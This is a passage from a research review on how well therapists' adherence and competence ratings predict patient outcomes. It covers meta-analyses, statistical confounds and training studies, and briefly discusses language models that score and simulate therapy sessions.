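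Much higher figures come from simulations. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) had one language model play the therapist, another play the patient, and a third score the conversation on items from the CTS. Its scores had an ICC of 0.934 with the average of 16 human raters. Averaging cancels out individual raters' errors, so it is easier to agree with the average than with one person. Against single raters, the ICC ranged from 0.669 to 0.950. Thirteen of the 16 raters were recruited online, and only three were physicians with experience of the treatment. The conversations were also easy to tell apart, because the simulated therapist had been instructed to behave as a novice, an intermediate or an expert. Its average item scores at these levels were 0.83, 2.18 and 4.38. Real trainees close to the pass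 mark would differ far less.

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had a model score ten-turn dialogues with therapy chatbots. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with those of human raters across the 11 CTS items. They compared this with a reliability of 0.59 among human raters in an early study of the scale. The comparison is loose because the two figures are different statistics from different kinds of conversation.

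For now, the results on real sessions support using models to decide which recordings an expert should hear, which is roughly what Pillai and colleagues recommend. Scoring every session would greatly reduce the problem of unrepresentative recordings, but it would not remove errors that a model makes every time. Pillai and colleagues worked from transcripts, so their models had no information about tone of voice, and one model they tested was off in the same direction in every set-up, by roughly 8 to 28 percentage points. Averaging a hundred sessions would not reduce that error.

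None of these three studies tested the scores against patients' recovery. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer. It scored 1,573 sessions and related therapists' behaviour to how much clients disclosed and what emotions they expressed, although a client can disclose a lot in a session without getting better afterwards. In a preprint of the study, ICCs with human raters ranged from 0.60 for one aspect of empathy to 0.81 for rapport.

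da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, reviewed 73 sources and warn against treating accurate scores, better trainees and healthier clients as interchangeable. In one study they describe, trainees improved after feedback from an AI system, but an AI system also scored the improvement, so they may simply have learned what it rewards. In another, symptoms fell at a university clinic that used AI-supported supervision, but nothing in the design could separate the effect of the AI from that of the therapy.

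## Testing therapists' scores against patients' outcomes

Dozens of studies have compared therapists' scores for adherence or competence with how much their patients improved. Most are small. The average sample in the largest review had 90 patients and 16 therapists, and with 90 patients chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight.

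### The average correlations

*Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies, nearly all with adult patients, in which observers had rated the therapists. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence (from 32 correlations) and 0.07 for competence (from 17), and neither differed significantly from zero. Webb and colleagues suggested that adherence and competence may play little part in whether symptoms improve, but warned against relying on the averages because results varied so much from study to study.

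Some early studies also measured adherence poorly. Power and colleagues point out that studies from the 1980s and 1990s sometimes used stand-ins for it, such as how often therapists interpreted patients' feelings towards them. A therapist who makes more of these interpretations isn't necessarily following a protocol more closely.

Zarafonitis-Müller, Kuhr and Bechdolf (2014), in *The relationship between therapist's competence and adherence to outcome in cognitive-behavioural therapy*, limited their meta-analysis to CBT. They found a correlation of 0.24 between competence and outcome, and 0.38 for depression, but no significant link between adherence and outcome. They had few studies, and later counts differ. Power and colleagues count seven, while Bjaastad, Gjestad and colleagues (2023), in *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, count 13.

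The pattern was reversed for children and adolescents. Collyer and colleagues reviewed 35 studies, about half of them on young people with behaviour problems, and family therapy was the most common treatment. Adherence had a small but significant correlation with outcome (0.096, from 29 results), while competence had almost none (0.026, from nine results). Five results for a combined score averaged 0.06, which was not significant. When a study reported only that a link was not significant, the reviewers entered it as zero, which may have lowered the averages.

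Of the 29 studies of adherence, 24 reported a significant link with at least one outcome. That count makes the link look much stronger than the average correlation does, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance, but a study that measures several outcomes has several chances to find a significant link. Missing studies are another concern, because Collyer and colleagues left out unpublished dissertations, which Webb and colleagues had included. A statistical test found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, though it may have been too weak to detect such a bias. The correlation for adherence fell to 0.07 when the reviewers assumed moderate publication bias and reversed to −0.19 when they assumed severe bias.

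*A meta-analysis investigating the correlation between treatment integrity and youth client outcomes* (Martinez, 2020) used a method that can handle several correlations from the same study, whereas earlier reviewers had averaged them or picked one. Across 30 studies of young people, the mean correlation was −0.11, or −0.09 with estimates for missing results. Martinez presents this as a small link between integrity and outcome, not as a sign of harm, so the correlation is presumably negative because lower symptom scores mean better health. If so, the link is about the same size as the one Collyer and colleagues found for adherence.

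The largest review, by Power and colleagues, covers 62 studies of adults. They accepted only trained raters' scores of real sessions, not role-plays or therapists' ratings of themselves. In studies that analysed patients as independent cases, competence correlated significantly with outcome (0.17), but adherence did not (0.06).

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to 2.9% of the variance in outcomes. In the earlier example of a depression questionnaire, a therapist one standard deviation above the average would be associated with 1.7 points of extra improvement instead of one. About 277 of the 500 patients with the more competent therapists would be in the half that improved more, instead of 266.

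The reviewers had excluded some studies that Webb and colleagues used. When they added back nine correlations from those studies, the correlation with outcomes stayed at 0.17 for competence and fell to 0.05 for adherence, so the exclusions don't explain why the reviewers found a stronger link for competence. But they also estimated that 78% of the variation between studies in the competence results, and 71% in the adherence results, was beyond what chance would produce.

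### Grouping patients by therapist

Patients who share a therapist are not independent cases. Suppose Anna's sessions average 50 for competence and her patients improve by an average of 12 points, while Ben's sessions average 40 and his patients improve by 8. Within each caseload, patients who had better-rated sessions improve no more than the rest. An analysis that pools all the patients will still find that competence and improvement rise together, but only because Anna differs from Ben. Her patients may do better because she is more skilful, because she is warmer, or because they are easier to treat.

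A hierarchical analysis takes account of which therapist treated each patient. It typically allows each therapist a different average outcome, so a general difference between Anna's and Ben's results has less effect on the correlation. It also tends to widen the margin of error because it accounts for the small number of therapists in a study. Power and colleagues pooled the studies that used this kind of analysis separately from the others. Their results are shown here with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, which give roughly the range of correlations that fit the data.

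| Score | Patients treated as independent | Patients grouped by therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16), 37 samples | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25), 8 samples |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26), 32 samples | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21), 7 samples |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23), 4 samples | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43), 3 samples |

The correlation for competence drops from 0.17 to 0.03. The larger figure may mostly reflect other differences between therapists, such as warmth. But the two figures come from different sets of analyses, so the drop could also reflect different patients, treatments or rating scales. The seven grouped samples had only 517 patients, and their interval reaches 0.21, so they don't rule out a correlation of 0.17.

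Grouping can also correct too much. If skill is mostly a lasting quality of the therapist, its effect would appear in the difference between Anna's results and Ben's, so an analysis that discounts this difference will discount some of the effect of skill.

Integrity is the only score with a significant correlation in both columns. Power and colleagues treat this as new evidence that technical skill matters, though they call the finding preliminary. The figure of 0.23 comes from only roughly 16 therapists, since the three grouped samples averaged about five each. Researchers also defined integrity differently. Some combined adherence and competence into one score, others checked whether therapists had strayed into a different treatment, and some used a combined score without calling it integrity.

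Five of the seven integrity samples were of people in treatment for substance use. Power and colleagues conclude that integrity may matter particularly in treating depression and anxiety, but none of the samples was of patients with depression, and only one was of patients with anxiety disorders.

### Differences between disorders and therapies

The review had enough data to compare disorders only among the ungrouped studies. The correlation between competence and outcome was 0.34 for anxiety disorders, 0.25 for depression, 0.06 for trauma and −0.11 for addiction. These differences were significant.

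The negative correlation for addiction comes from four samples, and its interval runs from −0.36 to 0.14, so the true correlation could be zero or slightly positive. Taken alone, it is not evidence that skilful therapists do harm, but it is a reason not to assume that a link found in depression will hold in addiction treatment. Research on adolescents who use drugs is also mixed. Collyer and colleagues cite one study in which competence predicted outcome in motivational interviewing, a short treatment that draws out the patient's own reasons for change, and another in which it did not predict outcome in CBT or family therapy.

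The high figure for anxiety needs the same caution. It would account for 11.6% of the variance, but it comes from five samples, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.60.

Competence correlated most strongly with patients' outcomes in cognitive therapy (0.37) and CBT (0.21). The correlation was close to zero in motivational interviewing (0.01) and emotion-focused therapy (−0.05). Power and colleagues suggest that CBT may depend more on skill because the therapist must carry out many complex techniques while staying empathic and collaborative. They also recognise that either the treatment or the disorder could explain the difference, because researchers mostly tested cognitive therapy and CBT on anxiety and depression, and emotion-focused therapy on trauma.

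Neither the disorder nor the type of therapy made a significant difference to the correlation between adherence and outcome, in adults or in young people. Among young people, adherence correlated significantly with outcome when observers, therapists or supervisors rated it, and the correlation was smaller (0.04) and not significant when clients did. But the difference between kinds of rater was not itself significant, so Collyer and colleagues could not conclude that clients' ratings are less informative.

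### How much individual studies disagree

*Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports one of the strongest links. Five trained raters watched two sessions per patient and scored them on the scale designed for that treatment, and other assessors judged how much the patients had improved. Competence predicted improvement on both outcome measures, with coefficients of 0.79 and 0.59. These come from a hierarchical regression, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlations above. The link may be clear partly because all the patients had the same disorder and received the same treatment, and the scale suited both.

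Bergvall and colleagues found much less in two Stockholm clinics, where 23 therapists treated 85 patients for a range of disorders. The treatment seemed to work, since 54% of patients improved reliably on the measure for their main disorder. But the therapists' role-play scores were not associated with improvement on any of the five outcome measures.

Adherence ratings produced almost as few significant results. The team tested ratings by patients, therapists and observers against each of the five outcomes and found a significant association in two of the 15 combinations. They dismissed both as negligible, with an effect size of 0.03. That figure appears to be the effect of a single point on an adherence scale that runs to 104, so a realistic difference between therapists would have a larger effect. A better reason to discount the two results is that about one of the 15 tests would be significant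 by chance, and these two involved different raters and different outcomes.

The Stockholm study was probably too small to detect a link of the usual size between therapists' scores and patients' outcomes. Each of the 23 therapists had only one competence score, so the test of competence in effect had a sample of 23. Patients' ratings of their working relationship with the therapist did not predict improvement either, although they have in many other studies.

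Bjaastad and colleagues followed up young people with anxiety disorders whom 17 therapists had treated at seven Norwegian clinics, using a ten-session CBT manual. An average of 3.9 years after treatment, neither adherence nor competence on its own predicted the young people's symptoms or whether they still had a diagnosis. The combination predicted one outcome, loss of the main diagnosis. Adherence was more strongly associated with this outcome when therapists were more competent, and each additional standard deviation of competence multiplied the odds ratio for adherence by 1.85.

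This result fits Fairburn and Cooper's view that doing the right things helps only if the therapist does them well, which Bjaastad and colleagues cite in support. But they tested seven interactions between predictors for each outcome, and this one was significant for only one of four outcomes. It did not predict the loss of all diagnoses, or symptoms as rated by the young people or their parents. The pattern was also different at the end of treatment, when higher adherence went with better outcomes and higher competence with worse ones, although competence seemed to help when the therapist had formal CBT training. Adherence and competence scores correlated at 0.80 in this trial, so their effects are very hard to separate.

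Branson, Shafran and Myles (2015), in *Investigating the relationship between competence and patient outcome with CBT*, found a link between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes only at the extremes. The most competent tenth of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst, according to Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*. A tenth of the therapists in a study is often only a handful of people, so a few unusual caseloads could produce this result. If the result holds up, clinics might gain more by finding and helping their weakest therapists than by raising everyone's score slightly.

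The link between quality and outcome may also depend on what the therapist is trying to do. Dagnan and colleagues rated sessions from a trial comparing behavioural activation with guided self-help for adults with intellectual disabilities and depression. Quality was not linked to outcome overall, but the relationship differed between the two treatments. They report that higher quality went with better outcomes in behavioural activation and worse ones in guided self-help, perhaps because a self-help coach has to do more when the patient is struggling. However, their coefficients seem to imply the reverse if higher scores on the depression scale mean more depression, as they normally do. The analysis was also unplanned and its result only just significant (*p* = 0.04), so it only weakly supports either pattern.

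*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) compared whole trials instead of individual therapists, using 50 studies that set humanistic therapies, such as client-centred therapy, against other treatments. The difference in symptoms between the treatments did not depend significantly on whether outside raters had confirmed adherence. This is only indirect evidence about adherence, because therapists in the unchecked trials may have followed their protocols just as closely. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which trials met the adherence standard (kappa = 0.51).

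Some researchers think the problem lies in the competence scales. *A process-based competence evaluation for evidence-based dissemination (PROCEED)* describes a Finnish project, due to run until 2028, to develop a new test of therapists' competence. The team expects the test to detect a link between competence and patients' outcomes.

### Comparison with the therapeutic alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between therapist and patient, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Power and colleagues cite an estimate that the alliance accounts for 7.7% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.28. Their own ungrouped figures correspond to 2.9% for competence and 0.4% for adherence. By these figures, the alliance predicts who will improve much better than either score does.

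The gap nearly disappears within CBT. Bergvall and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 72 CBT studies in which the alliance correlated 0.20 with outcome. The correlations for competence in CBT were similar, at 0.21 in the review by Power and colleagues and 0.24 in the one by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues. For young people, Bjaastad and colleagues cite alliance correlations of 0.14 and 0.19, somewhat above the 0.096 for adherence. In their own study, the alliance had no overall link with long-term outcome, and therapists' ratings of it predicted the loss of diagnoses only in group treatment.

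The alliance figures are also correlations, so they don't show that a good relationship makes patients improve. Patients who are already recovering may warm to their therapist. Patients often rate both the alliance and their own symptoms, so a hopeful patient may answer both questionnaires favourably.

Competence and the alliance may also overlap. Webb and colleagues found a significantly weaker link between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance. In the review by Power and colleagues, the correlation was 0.19 in the 28 samples without this control and −0.01 in the four with it, but the difference was not significant.

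A patient may trust her therapist because he asks good questions at the right moments. In that case, the alliance is one of the ways his skill helps her, and controlling for it removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. A weaker link between skill and outcome after this adjustment therefore does not show that the relationship, rather than skill, helps patients, or that raters mistake a friendly session for a skilful one.

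## How to interpret a weak link between scores and outcomes

Among adults, the average correlation with outcome is 0.06 for adherence and 0.17 for competence. A manual's techniques could still be useful despite these weak correlations. The scores may be too inaccurate to detect the techniques' effect, or therapists may mask it by giving the most help to the patients who are hardest to treat. The techniques may also do very little. The right explanation matters to a clinic because it should improve its ratings if the scores are inaccurate, but could stop rating adherence if the techniques make no difference.

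### Inaccurate scores and similar therapists

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation. The size of the effect depends on how reliable the two measures are:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose skill and improvement truly correlate at 0.30. If the competence scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the depression questionnaire 0.8, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.19. A larger sample would estimate 0.19 more precisely but would not bring it closer to 0.30.

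The correlation weakens further when all the therapists in a study are about equally good, which researchers call range restriction. Trials encourage this by selecting therapists, training them together and correcting those who drift. Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999), in *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change*, analysed a depression trial with four therapists, who had six months of intensive training before their first study patient and then supervision twice a week. If *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the study divided by the standard deviation among therapists in general, then:

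*r* in the narrower group = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Halving the spread makes *u* 0.5, and the correlation of 0.19 falls to about 0.10.

That calculation keeps the reliability of the scores at 0.5 for simplicity. But if the spread of therapists' real skill halved while raters' errors stayed the same size, error would make up more of the variation in scores, so reliability would fall to 0.2 and the observed correlation to about 0.06. A true correlation of 0.30 could therefore look as weak as the average correlation for adherence.

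Researchers can also reverse the first formula to estimate the correlation they would find with perfect measures. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation for adherence rises from 0.06 to 0.09 and the one for competence from 0.17 to 0.27. The margin of error grows in proportion, so the interval for adherence widens from −0.03 to 0.16 to −0.05 to 0.25. The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed reliability. If the competence scores had a reliability of only 0.15, the correlation for competence would rise from 0.17 to 0.49.

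A better test is to rate more sessions with more raters, recruit therapists of very different ability, and see whether the correlation rises. Some indirect evidence suggests it would. Power and colleagues note that recent reviews have found stronger links than the earliest one did, and suggest that random sampling of sessions and double rating have made scores more reliable. But they also note that newer studies tested protocols designed for particular disorders, which may work better when therapists deliver them well.

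Range restriction probably can't explain every weak result. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which adherence and competence varied significantly among therapists even in trials with intensive training and supervision.

### Therapists who adjust to their patients

Even perfect scores won't show the effect of a technique if therapists give each patient about as much of it as she needs. Stiles and Shapiro (1994), in *Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor*, challenged the assumption that techniques behave like drugs, so that patients who receive more of an active ingredient should improve more. They measured five kinds of verbal technique in the treatment of 39 clients, most of them depressed, and compared these with the rate of change on three symptom measures. They did not find the expected correlations,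 but with so few clients a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. Their argument against the drug assumption doesn't depend on this result.

Suppose depressed patients with the easiest possible cases would improve by 12 points without a certain technique. Each unit of difficulty reduces improvement by 2 points, and each unit of the technique adds 2. Therapists recognise how difficult each case is and use one unit of the technique for each unit of difficulty.

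| Patient | Difficulty | Technique | Improvement without the technique | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Elin | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Elin would not have improved at all without the technique, but she received three times as much of it as Carla and improved by the same amount. A correlation is undefined when one measure never varies, and if improvement varies a little for unrelated reasons, its expected correlation with technique is zero.

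If the therapists respond to difficulty but give only half as much technique, the three patients receive 1, 2 and 3 units and improve by 10, 8 and 6 points. The correlation is −1, and a researcher might conclude that the technique does harm. If the therapists ignore difficulty, and technique varies as much as difficulty does, the correlation is about 0.71. The technique is equally effective in all of these cases.

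*The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives a more realistic example. Psychodynamic therapists, who interpret the hidden meaning of what clients say and do, may have to repeat and rephrase their interpretations for clients with little insight. If those clients also tend to do worse, more interpretation will be associated with worse outcomes even if interpretation helps.

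Therapists seem to adjust in this way even when they work from a manual. *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* describes a study of two manualised treatments for depression. Therapists tended to focus more on feelings and relationships with clients who became overinvolved with other people, and to use more cognitive and behavioural techniques with clients who kept their distance. The two groups of clients had about equally good outcomes. Successful adjustment would produce this result, but it would also occur if the mix of techniques made no difference.

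A positive correlation can also be misread, because it may show only that most therapists use too little of a technique. Patients who received more of it would then do better. The correlation would reflect the size of the shortfall and could disappear once therapists used enough of the technique, even if the technique was important.

If responsiveness helps explain the weak link, ratings of competence and of the therapeutic alliance should correlate with outcome more strongly than counts of techniques do. Raters of competence judge whether the therapist did the right thing at the right time, so making too many interpretations would lower her score rather than raise it. The ungrouped results for adults fit this prediction. The results for young people don't, since adherence had the stronger link to outcome. Among adults, the advantage of competence disappears in the analyses that group patients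 by therapist.

Two critics, Silberschatz and Sechrest, thought the problem was a technical one that researchers could solve with more complex measures or analyses. Stiles replied in *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations* (1994) that following Sechrest's suggestions had produced no better result, and that researchers were misinterpreting correlations. His reply is not decisive, because better analyses would also find no link if the techniques had no effect.

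The responsiveness argument is hard to refute because it is compatible with a positive, negative or zero correlation, so researchers can too easily use it to explain away a disappointing result. Kramer and Stiles reviewed 178 works that cited the 1998 paper on responsiveness and judged that 120 acknowledged the problem without proposing any way to deal with it.

This explanation does, however, predict that among equally difficult patients, those who receive more of an effective technique should do better. Researchers could test this by measuring difficulty before treatment and again before each session, then comparing similar patients. The test would fail with Carla, Dev and Elin, because no two equally difficult patients received different amounts of technique. Real therapists match technique to difficulty less precisely, so the comparison is possible, though a poor measure of difficulty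 would leave some of the problem.

Researchers could also score the adjustments themselves. Boswell and colleagues want to train therapists in "if-then" responses to particular moments. If a patient withdraws or becomes confrontational, for example, the therapist might invite her to talk about the problem between them and accept part of the responsibility himself. A rater could count how many of these moments the therapist noticed and judge how well he responded. It would be hard to decide which responses should score well, because Boswell and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precise evidence about which repair works for which kind of rupture.

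Randomly assigning patients to receive more or less of a technique would stop the amount from depending on how difficult the case is, but therapists might compensate in other ways. *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* cites an experiment in which interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers whose children had been referred for help. All four styles drew out very similar amounts of information and feeling because both the interviewers and the mothers adjusted. An experiment that changes one technique therefore needs to record what else the therapist does.

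### Patients who are already improving

A patient who is starting to feel better is more likely to do her homework and answer questions thoughtfully. Her therapist will then look more skilful, so recovery can raise the competence score. The correlation may therefore overstate the effect of competence on recovery. Adherence scores could have the opposite bias if therapists work through more of the manual with patients who are not improving.

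How to interpret a weak link depends heavily on when the sessions were rated. In the trial that Feeley and colleagues analysed, depression scores fell by an average of 18.2 points over 12 weeks, and 81% of that fall had occurred by weeks 7 to 9. A researcher who rated a session in week 8 and compared the rating with total improvement would mostly be testing whether past improvement predicts the therapist's behaviour.

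Feeley and colleagues avoided this by rating the second session of 25 patients and correlating the scores with later change. The raters didn't know which session they were hearing or how the patient had fared. Concrete, problem-focused techniques of cognitive therapy, such as setting and following an agenda (Castonguay, 1996), predicted later improvement, with a correlation of 0.39. More abstract techniques, such as encouraging the patient's independence, had a correlation of only 0.06. The alliance had a correlation of −0.27, which was not significant.

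The researchers also rated sessions late in the treatment. Earlier improvement did not significantly predict how much the therapists used concrete techniques, so there was no sign that improvement had led the therapists to adhere more closely.

This result replicated an earlier finding by DeRubeis and Feeley, but 25 patients is very few. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.39 runs from about 0 to 0.68. The result was significant on a one-tailed test, which detects a link only in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-tailed test.

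Castonguay's team studied patients from the same trial but found that a better alliance went with less depression at the end of treatment. However, they rated a session between the fourth and the seventh and did not separate the improvement before it from the improvement after it, so their correlation may partly reflect the earlier improvement.

Strunk and colleagues applied similar reasoning to therapist competence in treating 60 patients with depression. According to Medical Xpress (2010), they compared the competence score for each session with the change in depression between sessions, and the raters did not know how the patients were progressing. Competence predicted improvement early in treatment, most clearly for patients with high anxiety or early-onset depression. Ohio State University's *Therapist competence matters and more for some patients than others* reports that Strunk suggested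 clinics assign these patients to their highest-rated therapists if other studies confirm the result.

Raters who can't see symptom scores may still learn that a patient is doing well if they hear her describe a good week. Improvement also tends to continue, so a patient who is recovering before session 3 may make her therapist look good in that session and keep recovering after it. Researchers need to adjust for earlier improvement as well as measure later outcomes.

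*The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* found no link between adherence and improvement in either direction in cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Adherence in the first five weeks correlated at −0.05 with later improvement, and earlier improvement did not predict later adherence. This is only weak evidence against the findings on early sessions because, as *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* notes, the adherence measure was an item that therapists reported themselves.

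Even when the scores come before the improvement, having an easier patient may explain both the high scores and the improvement, as Feeley and colleagues recognise. Sasso, Strunk and colleagues (2016) dealt with part of this problem by comparing different sessions with the same patient, for each of 57 depressed patients, which ruled out lasting differences between patients as an explanation. In these comparisons, only the use of cognitive methods predicted how symptoms had changed by the next session. Negotiating and structuring the session predicted change only in comparisons between patients, so that link may have arisen because some patients make a session easier to structure. The finding on cognitive methods is harder to dismiss, although a therapist might still use more of them in weeks when the patient happens to have more energy.

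### Too much adherence as well as too little

Perhaps therapists do best when they follow the manual fairly closely but not rigidly. A therapist with very low adherence may leave out the parts of the treatment that work, and one with very high adherence may ignore what the patient needs. Collyer and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Barber and colleagues that found such a curved relationship.

Suppose patients improve by 6 points when their therapists' adherence is 40%, by 10 points at 70%, and by 6 points again at 100%. Across the whole range, the correlation is zero. A clinic whose therapists scored between 40% and 70% would find a positive correlation, while a closely supervised trial with scores between 70% and 100% would find a negative one. If a curve like this explains the weak average correlation, more adherence should help in studies where it is generally low and do harm where it is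 generally high. This would be hard to check across studies because the scales differ so much. Within one study, researchers can add the square of the adherence score to their analysis to see whether the best outcomes fall in the middle of the range.

Later evidence that moderate adherence goes with the best outcomes is mixed. Hogue and colleagues (2008) studied cognitive behavioural and family therapy for adolescents who used drugs. Moderate adherence went with the largest falls in internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but higher adherence went with larger falls in behaviour problems. If both results are right, the best level of adherence depends on the problem being treated, even for the same patient.

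Barber and colleagues also suggested that highly competent therapists might do best with moderate adherence, presumably because they know when to depart from the manual. They did not find this pattern, but they thought competence had been too high overall for the study to detect it, which is again the problem of range restriction.

A curve can also appear when researchers mix patients who respond differently to adherence. Collyer and colleagues describe a study by Huppert and colleagues in which adherence predicted worse outcomes for clients with low motivation but had no link with outcome for highly motivated clients. They also cite evidence that strong adherence is associated with worse outcomes when the alliance is poor. Therapists may harm these patients by continuing to follow the manual. But therapists may also follow the manual more closely because a patient is resisting, in which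 case the high adherence results from treatment that was already going badly. Rating adherence before and after the resistance begins would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Whether specific techniques matter

The psychologist Bruce Wampold argues that therapies work mainly through what they have in common, such as the relationship with the therapist, and that their specific techniques contribute little. On this view, adherence correlates weakly with outcome because adherence has little effect. Power and colleagues describe a polarised dispute in which Wampold and Imel contest the need to follow specific models, while Roth and Pilling prescribe them.

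Wampold's view also fits the results of trials that compare therapies. Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott report in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?* that therapists from different schools demonstrably use different techniques, yet most reviews find little or no difference in how well their patients do. Differences between individual therapists fit this view too. Power and colleagues cite evidence that some therapists get better results more because of their interpersonal skills and attitudes than because of their technical skill.

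Defenders of specific techniques can reply that two treatments may work equally well for different reasons, as two drugs can lower blood pressure by different routes. *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* adds that therapists of every school adapt their techniques to the patient, which would tend to make their results more alike. It also mentions an exception to the general equality, which is that real-life exposure to the feared situation has consistently worked better than other behavioural procedures for phobias and some other anxiety disorders. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from comparing treatments. It shows that at least one technique matters, but it doesn't settle the question for depression.

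Kramer and Stiles object to comparing techniques with common factors because ratings of empathy or the alliance measure whether something went well, while a count of techniques measures only how often the therapist used them. Ratings of the timing and fit of techniques might predict outcome better. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* found a strong link between outcome and scores on a scale of this kind. This gives their objection some support, although the raters may have given higher marks to therapists whose patients were cooperative.

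The results from early sessions also fit poorly with Wampold's view. Feeley and colleagues found that ratings of the therapist's warmth and other general qualities had a correlation of −0.07 with later improvement, compared with 0.39 for concrete techniques. But they suggest that all their therapists may have been warm enough for the treatment to work, so extra warmth made no difference. The same could be true of techniques in a trial where every therapist delivers enough of them.

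A more direct test is to randomly assign patients to a treatment with or without a particular technique and compare how they do. Both versions need to take the same time and seem equally credible to patients and therapists, because any difference might otherwise come from attention or hope. If patients in a large trial do equally well without the technique, it probably isn't necessary, though another part of the treatment might be.

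### Studies that separate the explanations

Most of these explanations predict a weak correlation in an ordinary study, so repeating ordinary studies won't show which are correct. But the explanations predict different results if researchers change the design.

| If the explanation is ... | Rating more sessions | Comparing equally difficult patients | Relating early scores to later change | Randomly varying the technique |
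|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate scores | Link gets stronger | Little change | Little change | Technique helps |
| Therapists adjust to patients | Link stays weak | Link gets stronger | Link stays weak | Technique helps, unless therapists compensate |
| Improving patients raise the scores | Link remains | Link may remain | Link shrinks | Technique helps less than the link implied |
| Moderate adherence is best | Curve becomes clearer | Curve remains | Curve remains | Moderate amounts help most |
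| Techniques matter little | Link stays weak | Link stays weak | Link stays weak | Little or no benefit |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and their effects could partly cancel out. For example, recovery might inflate the correlation between competence and outcomes while unreliable scores reduce it. A study that used several raters and measured symptoms and difficulty before every session could estimate these effects together, but it would need far more therapists than most studies have had.

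Of these designs, only random assignment prevents patients' needs from affecting what they receive. Experiments on training also use random assignment, but they change the therapist's overall skill instead of a single technique. In the trial behind *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, for example, feedback made trainees more competent but did not reduce their patients' depression any further.

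## What happens when therapists are required to follow a manual

When a clinic starts requiring its therapists to follow a manual, it changes what they do with every patient, including those they would have treated differently. Correlations can't predict the effect, because the therapists with high adherence scores may be the ones who like the manual, while a requirement mostly affects everyone else. Studies that changed therapists' training, manuals or supervision provide better evidence.

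The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare treatment with a manual to treatment without one. Boswell and colleagues cite Truijens and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of such studies, which found no significant difference in outcome. Boswell and colleagues think this generally supports letting therapists improvise. But it equally supports using a manual when a clinic has some other reason to want one, such as training new staff, because patients did not do significantly worse with a manual.

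Manuals may make motivational interviewing less effective. Hettema, Steele and Miller (2005) reviewed trials of this treatment and found larger effects when therapists worked without a manual. That is plausible, because a manual that scheduled a plan for change in the last ten minutes would make the therapist press undecided clients instead of drawing out their own reasons to change. But nobody randomly assigned therapists to work with or without a manual, so the trials with manuals may also have treated harder problems or compared motivational interviewing with a stronger alternative. Either could make its effect look smaller. A fairer test would be to train all the therapists the same way and give a manual to a random half.

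### A year of training in a manual

The Vanderbilt II study followed 16 therapists through a year of training in time-limited dynamic psychotherapy, a short treatment that focuses on harmful patterns in the patient's relationships, including the one with the therapist. The eight psychiatrists and eight psychologists averaged 5.6 years in private practice. Each therapist treated two patients as usual, then attended two hours of training a week while treating a third under supervision, and then treated two more with the new method. Raters who didn't know whether a therapist had been trained scored the third session of each treatment.

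Henry, Strupp and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, found that training changed therapists' technique as the manual intended. The therapists asked more open-ended questions and explored the relationship with the patient more. But they unexpectedly began to treat patients worse in some ways. The researchers concluded that dictating specific techniques can change other parts of therapy in counterproductive ways.

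In a companion paper, also called *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993) examined which therapists had changed. The average adherence score rose from 113 to 153, nearly two standard deviations. Most of that increase came from the eight therapists taught by one of the two trainers. Their average rose from 113 to 181, while the other trainer's group reached 125.

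The two trainers had written the manual together and taught the same curriculum, so a member of the team listened to 40 hours of training sessions to find out what differed. The more successful trainer treated the therapists as novices in this method. He set specific tasks, stopped the tape to ask what they had been thinking, and told them exactly what they had done well. The other treated them as fellow experts and discussed the patient in broader terms. Henry and colleagues recommend the first approach even for experienced therapists. But there were only two trainers, so any other difference between them could explain the result.

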